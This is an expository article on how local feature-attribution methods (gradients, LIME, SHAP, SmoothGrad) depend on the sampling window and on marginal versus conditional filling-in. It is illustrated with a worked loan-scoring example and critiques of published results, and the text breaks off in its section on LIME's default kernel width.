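# How local explanations depend on the sampling region and on marginal or conditional sampling

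## What local explanations compute and where they must sample

A local explanation is a set of scores, one for each input feature, that measures how much each feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. If a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, a local explanation divides responsibility for the rejection among income, debt, length of employment and the model's other inputs. A global explanation instead describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

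A linear model's coefficients already largely explain its predictions. Tree ensembles and neural networks perform too many operations for anyone to determine a feature's role from the parameters. Regulators also increasingly want reasons for predictions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the European Union's data protection rules and the notices that American lenders must give people they reject. Explanations also expose models that make correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

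To compute such scores, a method compares the model's output at the explained input (the input whose prediction is being explained) with its output at other inputs. The scores depend on which other inputs are used, and methods choose them differently. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

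A loan model with two features is enough to show how this happens. Let $x_1$ be income and $x_2$ debt, both in standard deviations from the average applicant, so that 0 is average and 1 is fairly high. Across applicants the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5, because people who earn more tend to owe more. The model's score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1x_2.$$

Income raises the score, debt lowers it, and the product makes debt less damaging for high earners. The applicant in question has income 1 and debt 2, which gives a score of 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. The average score over all applicants is 0.5, because the two linear terms average to zero and the product averages to the correlation between income and debt.

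### Gradients, local linear fits and Shapley values

The gradient lists the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Here the rates are $3 + x_2$ for income and $-2 + x_1$ for debt, so the gradient at (1, 2) is (5, −1). It depends only on how the model behaves arbitrarily close to the explained input. It also requires a smooth function, which tree ensembles are not, because their output changes in steps.

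A local linear fit is a linear model that approximates the black-box model in some region around the input being explained. Its coefficients serve as the scores. The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in the same 2016 paper.

1. Describe the explained input by a row of on/off switches, for example one for each word of a text or each patch of an image.
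2. Make perturbed copies by switching off random subsets, some small and some large.
3. Turn each copy back into an input that the model accepts, with the words missing or the patches greyed out, and record the model's output.
4. Give each copy $z$ the weight $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the explained input $x$.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares, after a preliminary regression has picked out a small number of features to keep.

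With numerical features, one can skip the switches, draw points directly and fit a plane. Either way, the method evaluates the model at points around the explained input, and the weighted distribution of those points is called the sampling window. The number $\sigma$, generally called the bandwidth and in LIME the kernel width, sets the window's width. If the points are loan applicants from the whole population, a very small $\sigma$ gives slopes close to the gradient, (5, −1), while a $\sigma$ large enough to weight every applicant equally gives (3, −2).

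Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share out a joint payoff. Chen and colleagues offer the picture of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up: each employee's share is the profit that he or she adds on arrival, averaged over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. For a model, the features are the employees. The value function $v(S)$ gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are available, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

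$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. With two features there are only two orders, income first or debt first, and the sum shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\,[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(12) - v(2)],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\,[v(2) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12\,[v(12) - v(1)].$$

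Here $v(1)$ is the value with income alone, $v(12)$ the value with both features, and $v(\varnothing)$ the value with neither. The two features' scores add up to $v(12) - v(\varnothing)$, the gap between this applicant's score and the starting point. They are therefore in the same units as the applicant's score, whereas the gradient and the local linear fit give slopes.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, grouped several such methods under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), now the usual name for local explanations that use Shapley values of a model's prediction. Part of the appeal is a uniqueness theorem, by which only the Shapley value shares out the whole payoff, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff, and adds up correctly when two games are combined. But the theorem is about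 $v$, and a trained model gives us only $f$. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that different ways of getting from $f$ to $v$ produce very different scores, even though each set of scores is the Shapley value of its own game.

### Filling in what is missing

The term $v(1)$ is supposed to be the score of an applicant when the bank knows only their income. The model can't output this score because its formula also requires a value for debt, and no number means "unknown". Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) formalize this problem in *Explaining by Removing*. A model is a function of a complete input, but an explanation requires a function of an input and a subset of its features, so someone has to choose how to extend the first function to the second.

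The bank could train a second model on income alone, as some early methods did, but this approach can require up to $2^n$ models for $n$ features. Worse, the income-only model would learn to use income as a stand-in for debt, so its output would describe that model and not the one that scored the applicant. If the model is fixed, the remaining option is to fill in a value for the missing feature, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three rules for doing so as the most popular.

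Baseline filling-in takes the missing values from one reference input $b$. Writing $x_S$ for the features in $S$ and $\bar S$ for the rest,

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}).$$

Marginal sampling draws the missing values from their overall distribution, ignoring the features that stay, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Conditional sampling draws them from their distribution among cases that share the values of the features that stay:

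$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

In $v(2)$, the applicant's debt of 2 is kept and income is missing, so the score as a function of income is $5x_1 - 4$. A baseline at the average applicant sets income to 0 and returns −4. Marginal sampling averages the score over the incomes of all applicants, which have a mean of 0, and also returns −4. Conditional sampling uses only the incomes of people with a debt of 2, which have a mean of 1, and returns 1. The remaining terms are computed the same way.

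| Filling-in rule | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(12)$ | Income score | Debt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at the average applicant | 0 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 3 | −4 | 1 | 3.75 | −3.25 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Every row uses the same model and applicant. The baseline and marginal rows differ only in $v(\varnothing)$, because marginal sampling ignores the dependence between kept and missing features but preserves the dependence among the missing ones. When both features are missing, it draws income and debt together from the same person.

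The choice of baseline also needs justification. If the baseline is a reference applicant with income 1 and debt 0 instead of the average applicant, the income score drops from 4 to 0, because the applicant being explained earns the same as the reference applicant. When zero is the default baseline, its meaning depends on how the data are coded. In a linear example from Chen and colleagues, a man's gender receives a score of 0 when men are coded as 0 and −10 when men are coded as 1, though the two models make identical predictions.

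SHAP fits both of the last two rows of the table. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional expectation. They then approximated that with the marginal expectation, assuming independent features, and with a baseline at the mean, assuming the model is also linear. Covert and colleagues note that marginal sampling is the default in the SHAP software. For the loan applicant, whose two features are far from independent, the marginal approximation changes the income score from 1 to 3.75.

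### Additive functions and interaction terms

A function is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. The loan model without its product, $3x_1 - 2x_2$, is additive. With the product it is not, and the interaction term measures what income and debt contribute jointly beyond their separate contributions:

$$I_{12} = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\varnothing).$$

Under the average-applicant baseline, the interaction term is 1 − 3 + 4 + 0 = 2, which equals the product of the applicant's income and debt. Removing the product from the model lowers $v(12)$ to −1 and leaves the other three values unchanged, so the interaction term becomes 0.

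*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of this quantity, which subtracts from a group's value everything its smaller subgroups account for. A Shapley value splits each interaction term equally among the features involved. For income, this gives $\phi_1 = [v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12 I_{12}$, or 3 + 1 = 4 under the baseline, as in the table.

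The formula uses $v$ rather than $f$, so the interaction term depends on the filling-in rule. For the same applicant, marginal sampling gives an interaction term of 2.5. For an additive model, baseline and marginal filling-in always give zero, because each feature's own term cancels when the four values are combined. Conditional sampling can produce a spurious interaction, meaning a nonzero term for features whose effects the model only adds.

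### Distance, dependence and noise

A local explanation method has to settle how far from the explained input to sample and whether the missing features should depend on the kept ones. Sarpong and Commey treat these as separate questions, asking which neighbourhood counts as local and what it means for a feature to be absent. A method can combine the answers in any way. Nudging income and debt separately by a tenth of a standard deviation keeps the sampling region narrow but ignores the correlation between them. MAPLE, a relative of LIME, fits its linear model to real training cases that resemble the explained one, so it can use a narrow region and still preserve the correlation. Marginal sampling draws the missing features from the whole population and ignores their dependence on the kept ones.

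Conditional sampling preserves that dependence. It is not a local method, although its realistic-looking inputs make it easy to mistake for one. When no features are kept, it averages over every applicant, just as marginal sampling does. When the applicant's income is kept, debt still varies with a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1 under marginal sampling.

The choice between marginal and conditional sampling has a larger effect on how often the model receives off-distribution inputs, which are combinations of values that the data rarely or never contain. When debt is fixed at 2, marginal sampling pairs it with an income below −2 about once in 44 draws. Among people who have that debt, about one in 3,700 has such an income.

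LIME makes both choices at once, in an unusual way for tabular data. Covert and colleagues write that the software by default sorts each numerical feature into bins and replaces a missing value with a draw from a different bin, independently of the other features. The replacement thus depends on the value it was meant to hide, so they argue that tabular LIME does not fully remove a feature.

Random error is separate from both choices. A computer estimates $v(2)$ under marginal sampling by averaging $5x_1 - 4$ over a finite number of incomes. With 100 draws the standard error is 0.5, and with 10,000 it is 0.05. Two runs with different random seeds will therefore differ slightly, and using more draws reduces the difference. But the estimates converge to the marginal value, −4, so more draws do not bring them closer to the conditional value, 1.

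With many features, going through every order takes too much computation, so methods sample some of the orders, which adds further noise. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show both this noise and the effect of the sampling rule. They used conditional sampling to explain the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features, and repeated each estimate 20 times. When the features were independent, every estimate equalled the marginal scores of 1, 2 and 3. When features were correlated, the estimates converged more slowly and the correlated features shared credit. More sampling reduces the noise but does not remove this sharing.

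Conditional sampling has another source of error that extra draws may not fix. The data seldom contain enough people who match the applicant exactly. If nobody else in the loan data has exactly the same income or the same debt, the only match is the applicant, so $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ both equal 1 and each feature receives a score of 0.25, regardless of how the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi found this equal split for any input whose feature values are all unique. The usual remedies are to accept near matches or to fit a statistical model of the missing values, but a poor fit gives a wrong answer no matter how many samples one draws.

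### Two meanings of "interventional"

The literature often calls marginal sampling "interventional" and conditional sampling "observational". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) is the source of the term "interventional". It distinguishes an applicant's real income from the income entered into the model, and its intervention changes the entered value. Entering a new income doesn't change the debt field, so the missing features keep their overall distribution, as in marginal sampling.

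Other work uses "interventional" to mean a change in the world. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) reserves the term for filling in features according to the causal structure of the data, and calls the marginal rule "random". In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) also mean interventions on the real features, but they chose the word "causal" because "interventional" was already used for the marginal rule.

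The two readings give different answers, although both use the formula $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, where $do$ means setting a variable instead of observing it. Suppose that higher income leads people to borrow more, and that nothing else links income and debt. Raising a person's actual income to 1 then raises expected debt to 0.5, so $v(1)$ is 2.5, as under conditional sampling. Setting debt to 2 does not change income, so $v(2)$ is −4, as under marginal sampling. The scores are 3.5 for income and −3 for debt, which match none of the rows in the table.

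## How the width of the window changes gradients and local linear fits

A raw gradient can be misleading when a model's output fluctuates over tiny distances. In 2017 Daniel Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the explained input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies. A local linear fit uses only the model's outputs at such points, not its gradients. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved that the two methods have the same expected result when both draw their points from the same Gaussian distribution, so changing the width of that distribution changes both expected results in the same way.

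### Why averaged gradients equal fitted slopes

Let $a$ be a random point from a Gaussian window centred on the explained input $x$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely each feature varies in the window and which features vary together. SmoothGrad's expected output is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$. For the linear fit, Agarwal and colleagues use a simplified LIME for continuous features, which they call C-LIME. It gives all the points equal weight, because a Gaussian already places most of them near $x$, and fits a plane by ordinary least squares without selecting features first. (Standard LIME sorts numerical features into bins, so the result does not cover it.) Writing $w$ for the slopes of the fitted plane, the theorem is

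$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)] \;=\; w \;=\; \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

The second equality is the usual least-squares formula and does not require $a$ to be Gaussian. The fit minimizes the expected value of $[f(a) - b - w^\top(a-x)]^2$ over the intercept $b$ and the slopes $w$. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives $b = \mathbb{E}[f(a)]$, and doing the same for $w$ gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$.

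The first equality does require one, through a result called Stein's lemma. Take a single feature and a window with standard deviation $s$. The Gaussian density $p(a)$ is proportional to $\exp(-(a-x)^2/2s^2)$, so its derivative is $p'(a) = -(a-x)\,p(a)/s^2$. Multiplying the density by $a - x$ is therefore the same as differentiating it, apart from a factor of $-s^2$. This gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \int (a-x) f(a)\, p(a)\, da = -s^2\!\int f(a)\, p'(a)\, da = s^2\!\int f'(a)\, p(a)\, da.$$

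The last step is integration by parts, which moves the derivative from the density to the model. Dividing by $s^2$ leaves the average gradient.

Integration by parts fails if $f$ jumps. Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but it fails for a decision tree that outputs 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. The tree's gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so SmoothGrad returns zero at every width. A linear fit centered at the threshold has slope $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4/s$. Only the linear fit is therefore useful for tree ensembles.

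Another approach is to blur the model first, by replacing each output with its Gaussian average over the surrounding inputs, and then take the gradient. If the model has no jumps, this gradient equals the expected output of the version of SmoothGrad that averages signed gradients. The common variant that averages absolute values does not give the gradient of the blurred model.

To check the equivalence, Agarwal and colleagues trained small neural networks on simulated data, on the accounts of Polish companies (to predict bankruptcy) and on records of online shopping sessions. They set $s$ to 1 and scaled the real features to a standard deviation of 1. The average distance between the two explanations shrank as they drew more points, and about 100 points were enough for close agreement.

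### What a wider window adds

For a smooth model, a Taylor expansion shows what the width changes. Write $\varepsilon$ for the random displacement $a - x$. The slope for feature $i$ at the displaced point is

$$\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon) = \partial_i f(x) + \sum_j \varepsilon_j\, \partial_i\partial_j f(x) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k\, \partial_i\partial_j\partial_k f(x) + \dots$$

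The displacements average to zero, so the term with second derivatives disappears. The product $\varepsilon_j\varepsilon_k$ averages to the corresponding entry of $\Sigma$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\partial_i f(a)] = \partial_i f(x) + \tfrac12 \sum_{j,k} \Sigma_{jk}\, \partial_i\partial_j\partial_k f(x) + \dots$$

The first correction therefore comes from third derivatives. If the features vary independently with the same standard deviation $s$, this correction is $s^2/2$ times a sum of third derivatives, and the next is of order $s^4$. The third derivatives of linear and quadratic models are zero, so the width of a Gaussian window centred on the explained input has no effect on their explanations.

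The loan model $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_1x_2$ is quadratic, and its averaged gradient at income 1 and debt 2 is (5, −1) for every $s$. In the earlier fit to the whole population of applicants, the slopes moved from (5, −1) to (3, −2) as the bandwidth grew because the centre of the window moved. There are more applicants on the side of this applicant nearer the average, so a wider window pulls the centre towards the average applicant. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation 1, the centre lies at income 0.73 and debt 1.07, and the slopes are (4.07, −1.27), the gradient at that centre.

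The average gradient also doesn't show how much the gradient varies within the window. The loan model's slope for income is 3 plus the applicant's debt, so across the window it has standard deviation $s$ while its average stays at 5. VarGrad reports the variance of the gradients in the window instead of their average. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo, Choe and colleagues, 2018) expands both the average and the variance as series of partial derivatives and finds that the gradient at the explained input does not appear in the series for VarGrad. For the loan model, VarGrad gives $s^2$ for each feature, all of it due to the product of income and debt.

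The simplest function on which the width matters is a cubic. Take $f(x) = x^3 - 3x$ at $x = 0$. It falls between −1 and 1 and rises everywhere else. Its gradient is $3x^2 - 3$, and since the average of $a^2$ in the window is $s^2$, both methods return

$$3s^2 - 3.$$

The slope is −2.25 at $s = 0.5$, 0 at $s = 1$ and +9 at $s = 2$. So at the same input, the feature can appear to lower the output, have no effect, or raise it steeply, even though each slope is exact for its window.

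The shape of the window matters too. Suppose that the points come from a uniform distribution between $-h$ and $h$. The average of $a^2$ is now $h^2/3$, and the averaged gradient is $h^2 - 3$. The fitted slope is the covariance of $a$ and $f(a)$ divided by the variance of $a$. Since the average of $a^4$ is $h^4/5$, this works out as

$$\frac{h^4/5 - 3\,(h^2/3)}{h^2/3} = \frac{3h^2}{5} - 3.$$

The two methods no longer give the same result. At $h = 2$, the averaged gradient is +1 and the fitted slope is −0.6. The table compares the two window shapes at equal standard deviations, so $h = s\sqrt3$.

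| Standard deviation | Gaussian window, both methods | Uniform window, averaged gradient | Uniform window, fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | −2.25 | −2.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 4.2 |

The fitted slope is also an average of gradients, but its weights usually differ from the density of the window. For a uniform window, the weight at $a$ is proportional to $h^2 - a^2$, so the fit gives more weight to gradients near the middle, where the cubic is falling, while SmoothGrad weights all gradients in the window equally. The two sets of weights are the same only for a Gaussian window.

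### Fast variation and the spectral view

The cubic changes slowly. To see what happens to rapid variation, take $f(x) = \sin(wx)$, where a larger $w$ means faster oscillation. The gradient is $w\cos(wx)$, and averaging it over a Gaussian window gives

$$w\cos(wx)\; e^{-w^2s^2/2}.$$

The factor $e^{-w^2s^2/2}$ is close to 1 if the window is much narrower than one oscillation, and it falls rapidly towards zero once the window spans several. Expanding this factor in powers of $s$ reproduces the Taylor series term by term. The series as a whole is an expansion of Gaussian smoothing, so it does not support Seo and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They drew that conclusion because they found no separate smoothing term in the series.

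The function $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ is a straight line with a small ripple. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.1, but the gradient is 6 at 0 and −4 at $x = \pi/50$, about 0.06 away. SmoothGrad at 0 returns 1.22 with $s = 0.05$ and almost exactly 1 with $s = 0.1$. Whether 6 or 1 is the right answer at 0 depends on how large a change one is asking about. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the output by 0.058, nearly six times as much, while raising it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.97.

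*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a general account of the window's effect by treating functions as mixtures of waves, which is possible for a wide class of functions. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency $w$, which amplifies fast waves, while averaging over a window damps them. For a Gaussian window with standard deviation $s$, the combined effect is $w\,e^{-w^2s^2/2}$. This is a band-pass filter, largest at $w = 1/s$ and small for much slower or faster waves. Changing $s$ moves the band and can reverse the ranking of features. For example, $\sin(x_1) + 0.5\sin(10x_2)$ has gradient (1, 5) at the origin, so $x_2$ looks five times as important as $x_1$. With $s = 0.3$, the averaged gradient is (0.96, 0.06), and $x_1$ ranks first.

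Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two methods that don't require the user to choose a width. The first selects the width at which the filter best matches the mix of frequencies in the model, measured by cosine similarity. The second, SpectralLens, averages squared gradients over many widths drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the width at which each pixel's averaged squared gradient is largest.

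The theory behind these proposals wrongly describes averaged squared gradients with the same kind of band-pass filter. Its derivation replaces an average of squares with a quantity that is smoothed before it is squared. Squaring first removes the signs, so the positive and negative gradients of a wave can't cancel. For $\sin(wx)$, the averaged squared gradient tends to $w^2/2$ as the window widens, so the damping disappears. In the rippled line, the averaged gradient settles at 1 and the averaged squared gradient at 13.5, nearly all of it from the ripple. The formula therefore does not justify the supposedly optimal width.

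SpectralLens can still be computed, but averaging over widths amounts to using one composite window. Someone has to choose how often each width occurs and how large the widths can get. Mehrpanah and colleagues track how a classifier's uncertainty rises with noise and set the maximum width just before the trend becomes anomalous.

They also ran a deletion test on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using ImageNet photographs. The test removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the prediction collapses; lower scores are better. Squared SmoothGrad at a customary width, a tenth of the input's range, scored 0.157. SpectralLens scored 0.169 and the optimized width 0.187, so neither beat the customary width on this test, although the optimized width adapted better to a second collection, of food photographs.

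In practice, people mostly choose the width by eye. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses noise of 5 to 20% of the input's range and about 50 samples, based on Smilkov and colleagues' advice and its own comparison of the resulting images. It leaves open whether the fine grain that smoothing removes is an artefact or something the model learned.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the second view. They trace much of the grain to ReLU, a common network component with a sharp corner at zero, and argue that the network does rely on fast variation, so smoothing explains a surrogate of the model. They measure this "explanation gap" by how much smoothing lowers the average spatial frequency of the explanation. They propose training the network with a rounded ReLU instead. On three image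 datasets, more rounding gave plain gradients with less fine grain. This helps someone who can still choose the model, but it can't explain a network already in use.

### Local function approximation

The cubic has shown that an explanation can change with the window, and also with whether the method matches gradients or outputs inside it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turn these two choices into a general framework, local function approximation. An explanation is the simple model $g$, from some class $\mathcal{G}$, that comes closest to $f$ on average over a window $\mathcal{Z}$:

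$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $x_0$ is the input being explained, $\xi$ is the random disturbance applied to it, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how much $f$ and $g$ differ at the disturbed input. The framework allows only losses that average to zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the window or, for losses that compare gradients, differ only by a constant there.

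SmoothGrad fits this framework. If $g$ is linear with slopes $w$ and the loss is the squared distance between the two gradients, the best $w$ minimizes $\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_0+\xi) - w\|^2$. The mean minimizes expected squared distance, so $w$ is the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Han and colleagues place seven other methods in the same framework, including integrated gradients, occlusion and KernelSHAP. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, here zero, to the explained input and multiplies the result by the input. Occlusion switches off one feature at a time. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by a weighted regression, though it is doubtful that its window is local in any ordinary sense.

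| Method | Sampling window | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, width shrinking to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The end of that line nearest the input | Gradients |
| LIME | Features switched on or off, with more weight near the input | Outputs |
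| KernelSHAP | Features switched on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | Changes in output |

To choose among the methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation should recover the model whenever the model belongs to the simple class. With continuous features and a linear model, the first three methods in the table return the model's coefficients, and the other five return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. For the linear part of the loan model, $3x_1 - 2x_2$, the first group would give (3, −2) for the applicant with income 1 and debt 2, and the second would give (3, −4). This is partly a difference of units, and Han and colleagues note that a small change to the loss removes it. On/off sampling has a more serious problem with waves. If $\sin(wx)$ is zero at the explained input, it has the same value whether the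 feature is on or off, so the method misses the wave.

Tests of explanations use a sampling window too. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy for 100 cases, then disturbed the features that each explanation ranked lowest. If the explanation is good, this should barely change the prediction. The bottom five methods in the table did best when the disturbance set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added Gaussian noise. A benchmark that uses only one kind of disturbance will favour the methods that sample in the same way.

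### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use the framework to derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the smallest maximum loss that any simple model $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over the entire input space. The theorem guarantees that for any explanation $g^*$ whose loss stays below some small $\epsilon$ throughout its own window, there is another window around the same input in which the maximum loss of $g^*$ is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

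The proof starts from the point in the input space where $g^*$ has its highest loss. The new window is the uniform distribution along the straight line from the explained input to that point, so the maximum loss of $g^*$ on this window equals its highest loss anywhere. That loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any simple model can reach.

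For the cubic on the range from −2 to 2, with squared error and straight lines as the simple models, the line with the smallest worst-case error is $g = 0$. Its error is never more than 2, so $d(f, \mathcal{G}) = 4$. The tangent at zero, $g^* = -3x$, has an error of $|x|^3$. This is at most 0.001 within 0.1 of the explained input, but it reaches 8 at $x = 2$, where the squared error is 64. The interval from 0 to 2 is the second window whose existence the theorem guarantees.

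The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It holds the explanation fixed while the window changes, whereas a method could fit a new line in the new window. In the example, refitting between 0 and 2 reduces the average squared error from 9.1 to 0.8. The theorem also measures the maximum loss rather than the average, so a single bad point at the end of the line is enough to produce the loss, and that point may lie far from any real data. The theorem does not rule out one explanation working well across all the windows a user cares about, or one method beating another in each of them. If the model is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the guarantee is trivial. The theorem is still useful because it shows that asking for the best explanation of a nonlinear model makes no sense without naming a window.

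### Stability from one input to the next

Given how much depends on the window, why not always use a very narrow one? One reason is that two nearly identical applicants may then get very different explanations. Agarwal and colleagues bound this effect. If the model's gradient never exceeds $G$ in length, they state that moving the explained input by a distance $\delta$ changes the expected explanation by at most

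$$\frac{G}{2s}\,\delta.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of features, and halving the width doubles it. But its constant is too small, because the proof drops a factor of 2. The function $|x|$ is a counterexample. Its gradient has length 1, and at $x = 0$ the averaged gradient changes at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/s$, or about $0.8/s$, which exceeds the bound of $0.5/s$. A bound of $G\delta/s$ does hold, and it is still proportional to $1/s$.

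For the same function, widening the window makes the explanations far more stable but moves them far from the model's actual slopes. At −0.1 and 0.1, on either side of the corner, the slopes are −1 and 1. The averaged gradients at those points are −0.95 and 0.95 with $s = 0.05$, and −0.08 and 0.08 with $s = 1$. ReLU networks contain a great many such corners.

The bound is an upper limit, and a model without sharp corners may stay far below it. Agarwal and colleagues compared each explanation on the bankruptcy data with those of ten close neighbours. Narrower windows gave stable results with fewer random points, the opposite of what the bound might suggest. The networks used a smoother component than ReLU, so the true gradients probably differed little between neighbours. The remaining differences between explanations were mostly sampling error, which is smaller when the gradients in the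 window are similar. SmoothGrad also became stable with fewer points than C-LIME, at about 200.

### What a gradient reveals about the model elsewhere

People usually want an explanation to help them understand the model beyond a single point. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation can do this. Suppose we know only that the model belongs to some class of functions. Its prediction at the explained input rules out part of the class, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining class is less flexible than the class left by the prediction alone. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1 at $n$ random points.

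The gradient is informative for linear functions with bounded coefficients, because the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. It is uninformative if the function may depart from a straight line by even a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, as the rippled line does. It is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, and for the class of all such polynomials.

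The proof for differentiable functions starts with the function that best matches the random labels. Suppose we change this function only inside a ball around the explained input that is small enough to contain none of the $n$ points. We can then give it any gradient inside the ball, including the one in the explanation, without affecting its fit to the labels. Knowing the gradient therefore does not make the class any less flexible.

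Limiting the size of the gradient does not prevent this construction, because the gradient could still change direction abruptly. Günther and colleagues show that the gradient becomes informative if its rate of change between inputs is also limited. Polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients meet both conditions. "Informative" is a weak requirement here, because any reduction in flexibility counts. An uninformative gradient still correctly describes the model at that one point.

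Günther and colleagues expect many of their results to hold for gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods, though they do not prove it. For the class of all differentiable functions, even a large window does not help, because a function can match the labels at $n$ points with spikes so thin that they barely change the average over the window, and a slight adjustment elsewhere restores that average exactly.

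Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with bounded gradients, a gradient is informative if it comes with an additional guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the explained input. The stability of SmoothGrad's output doesn't provide this guarantee, because it is a property of the blurred model rather than the original. For the rippled line $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, SmoothGrad with $s = 0.1$ returns almost exactly 1 at every input, while the model's slope varies between −4 and 6.

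## The bandwidth in LIME

Standard LIME for tabular data draws points across the whole range of the data. Its kernel width only changes how much each point counts in the fit, whereas the width of a Gaussian window determines how close the points fall to the explained input. The kernel width therefore has little effect at its default value, and at very small values the explanation disappears.

### Bins, draws and weights

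Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the software's default procedure for numerical features:

1. Cut each feature's range into bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The default is four bins.
2. To make an artificial input, pick a bin at random for each feature, independently of the others, and draw a value inside it from a truncated bell curve.
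3. Record a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the explained input, and a 0 for each that did not.
4. Give the artificial input the weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of zeros and $\nu$ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the black-box outputs from the ones and zeros, using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

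LIME generates 5,000 artificial inputs by default. Each coefficient compares the explained input's bin with the other bins, so it is not a slope. For the loan applicant with a debt of 2, the bin is the top quarter of debts, which starts at 0.67. An applicant with the same income and a debt of 0.7 gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but an applicant with a debt of 0.6 may get a very different explanation.

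### The default kernel width

The source file *lime tabular* sets the default kernel width to $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. This gives 2.4 for 10 features, 3.4 for 20 and 7.5 for 100. Garreau and von Luxburg print the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$, which is slightly larger.

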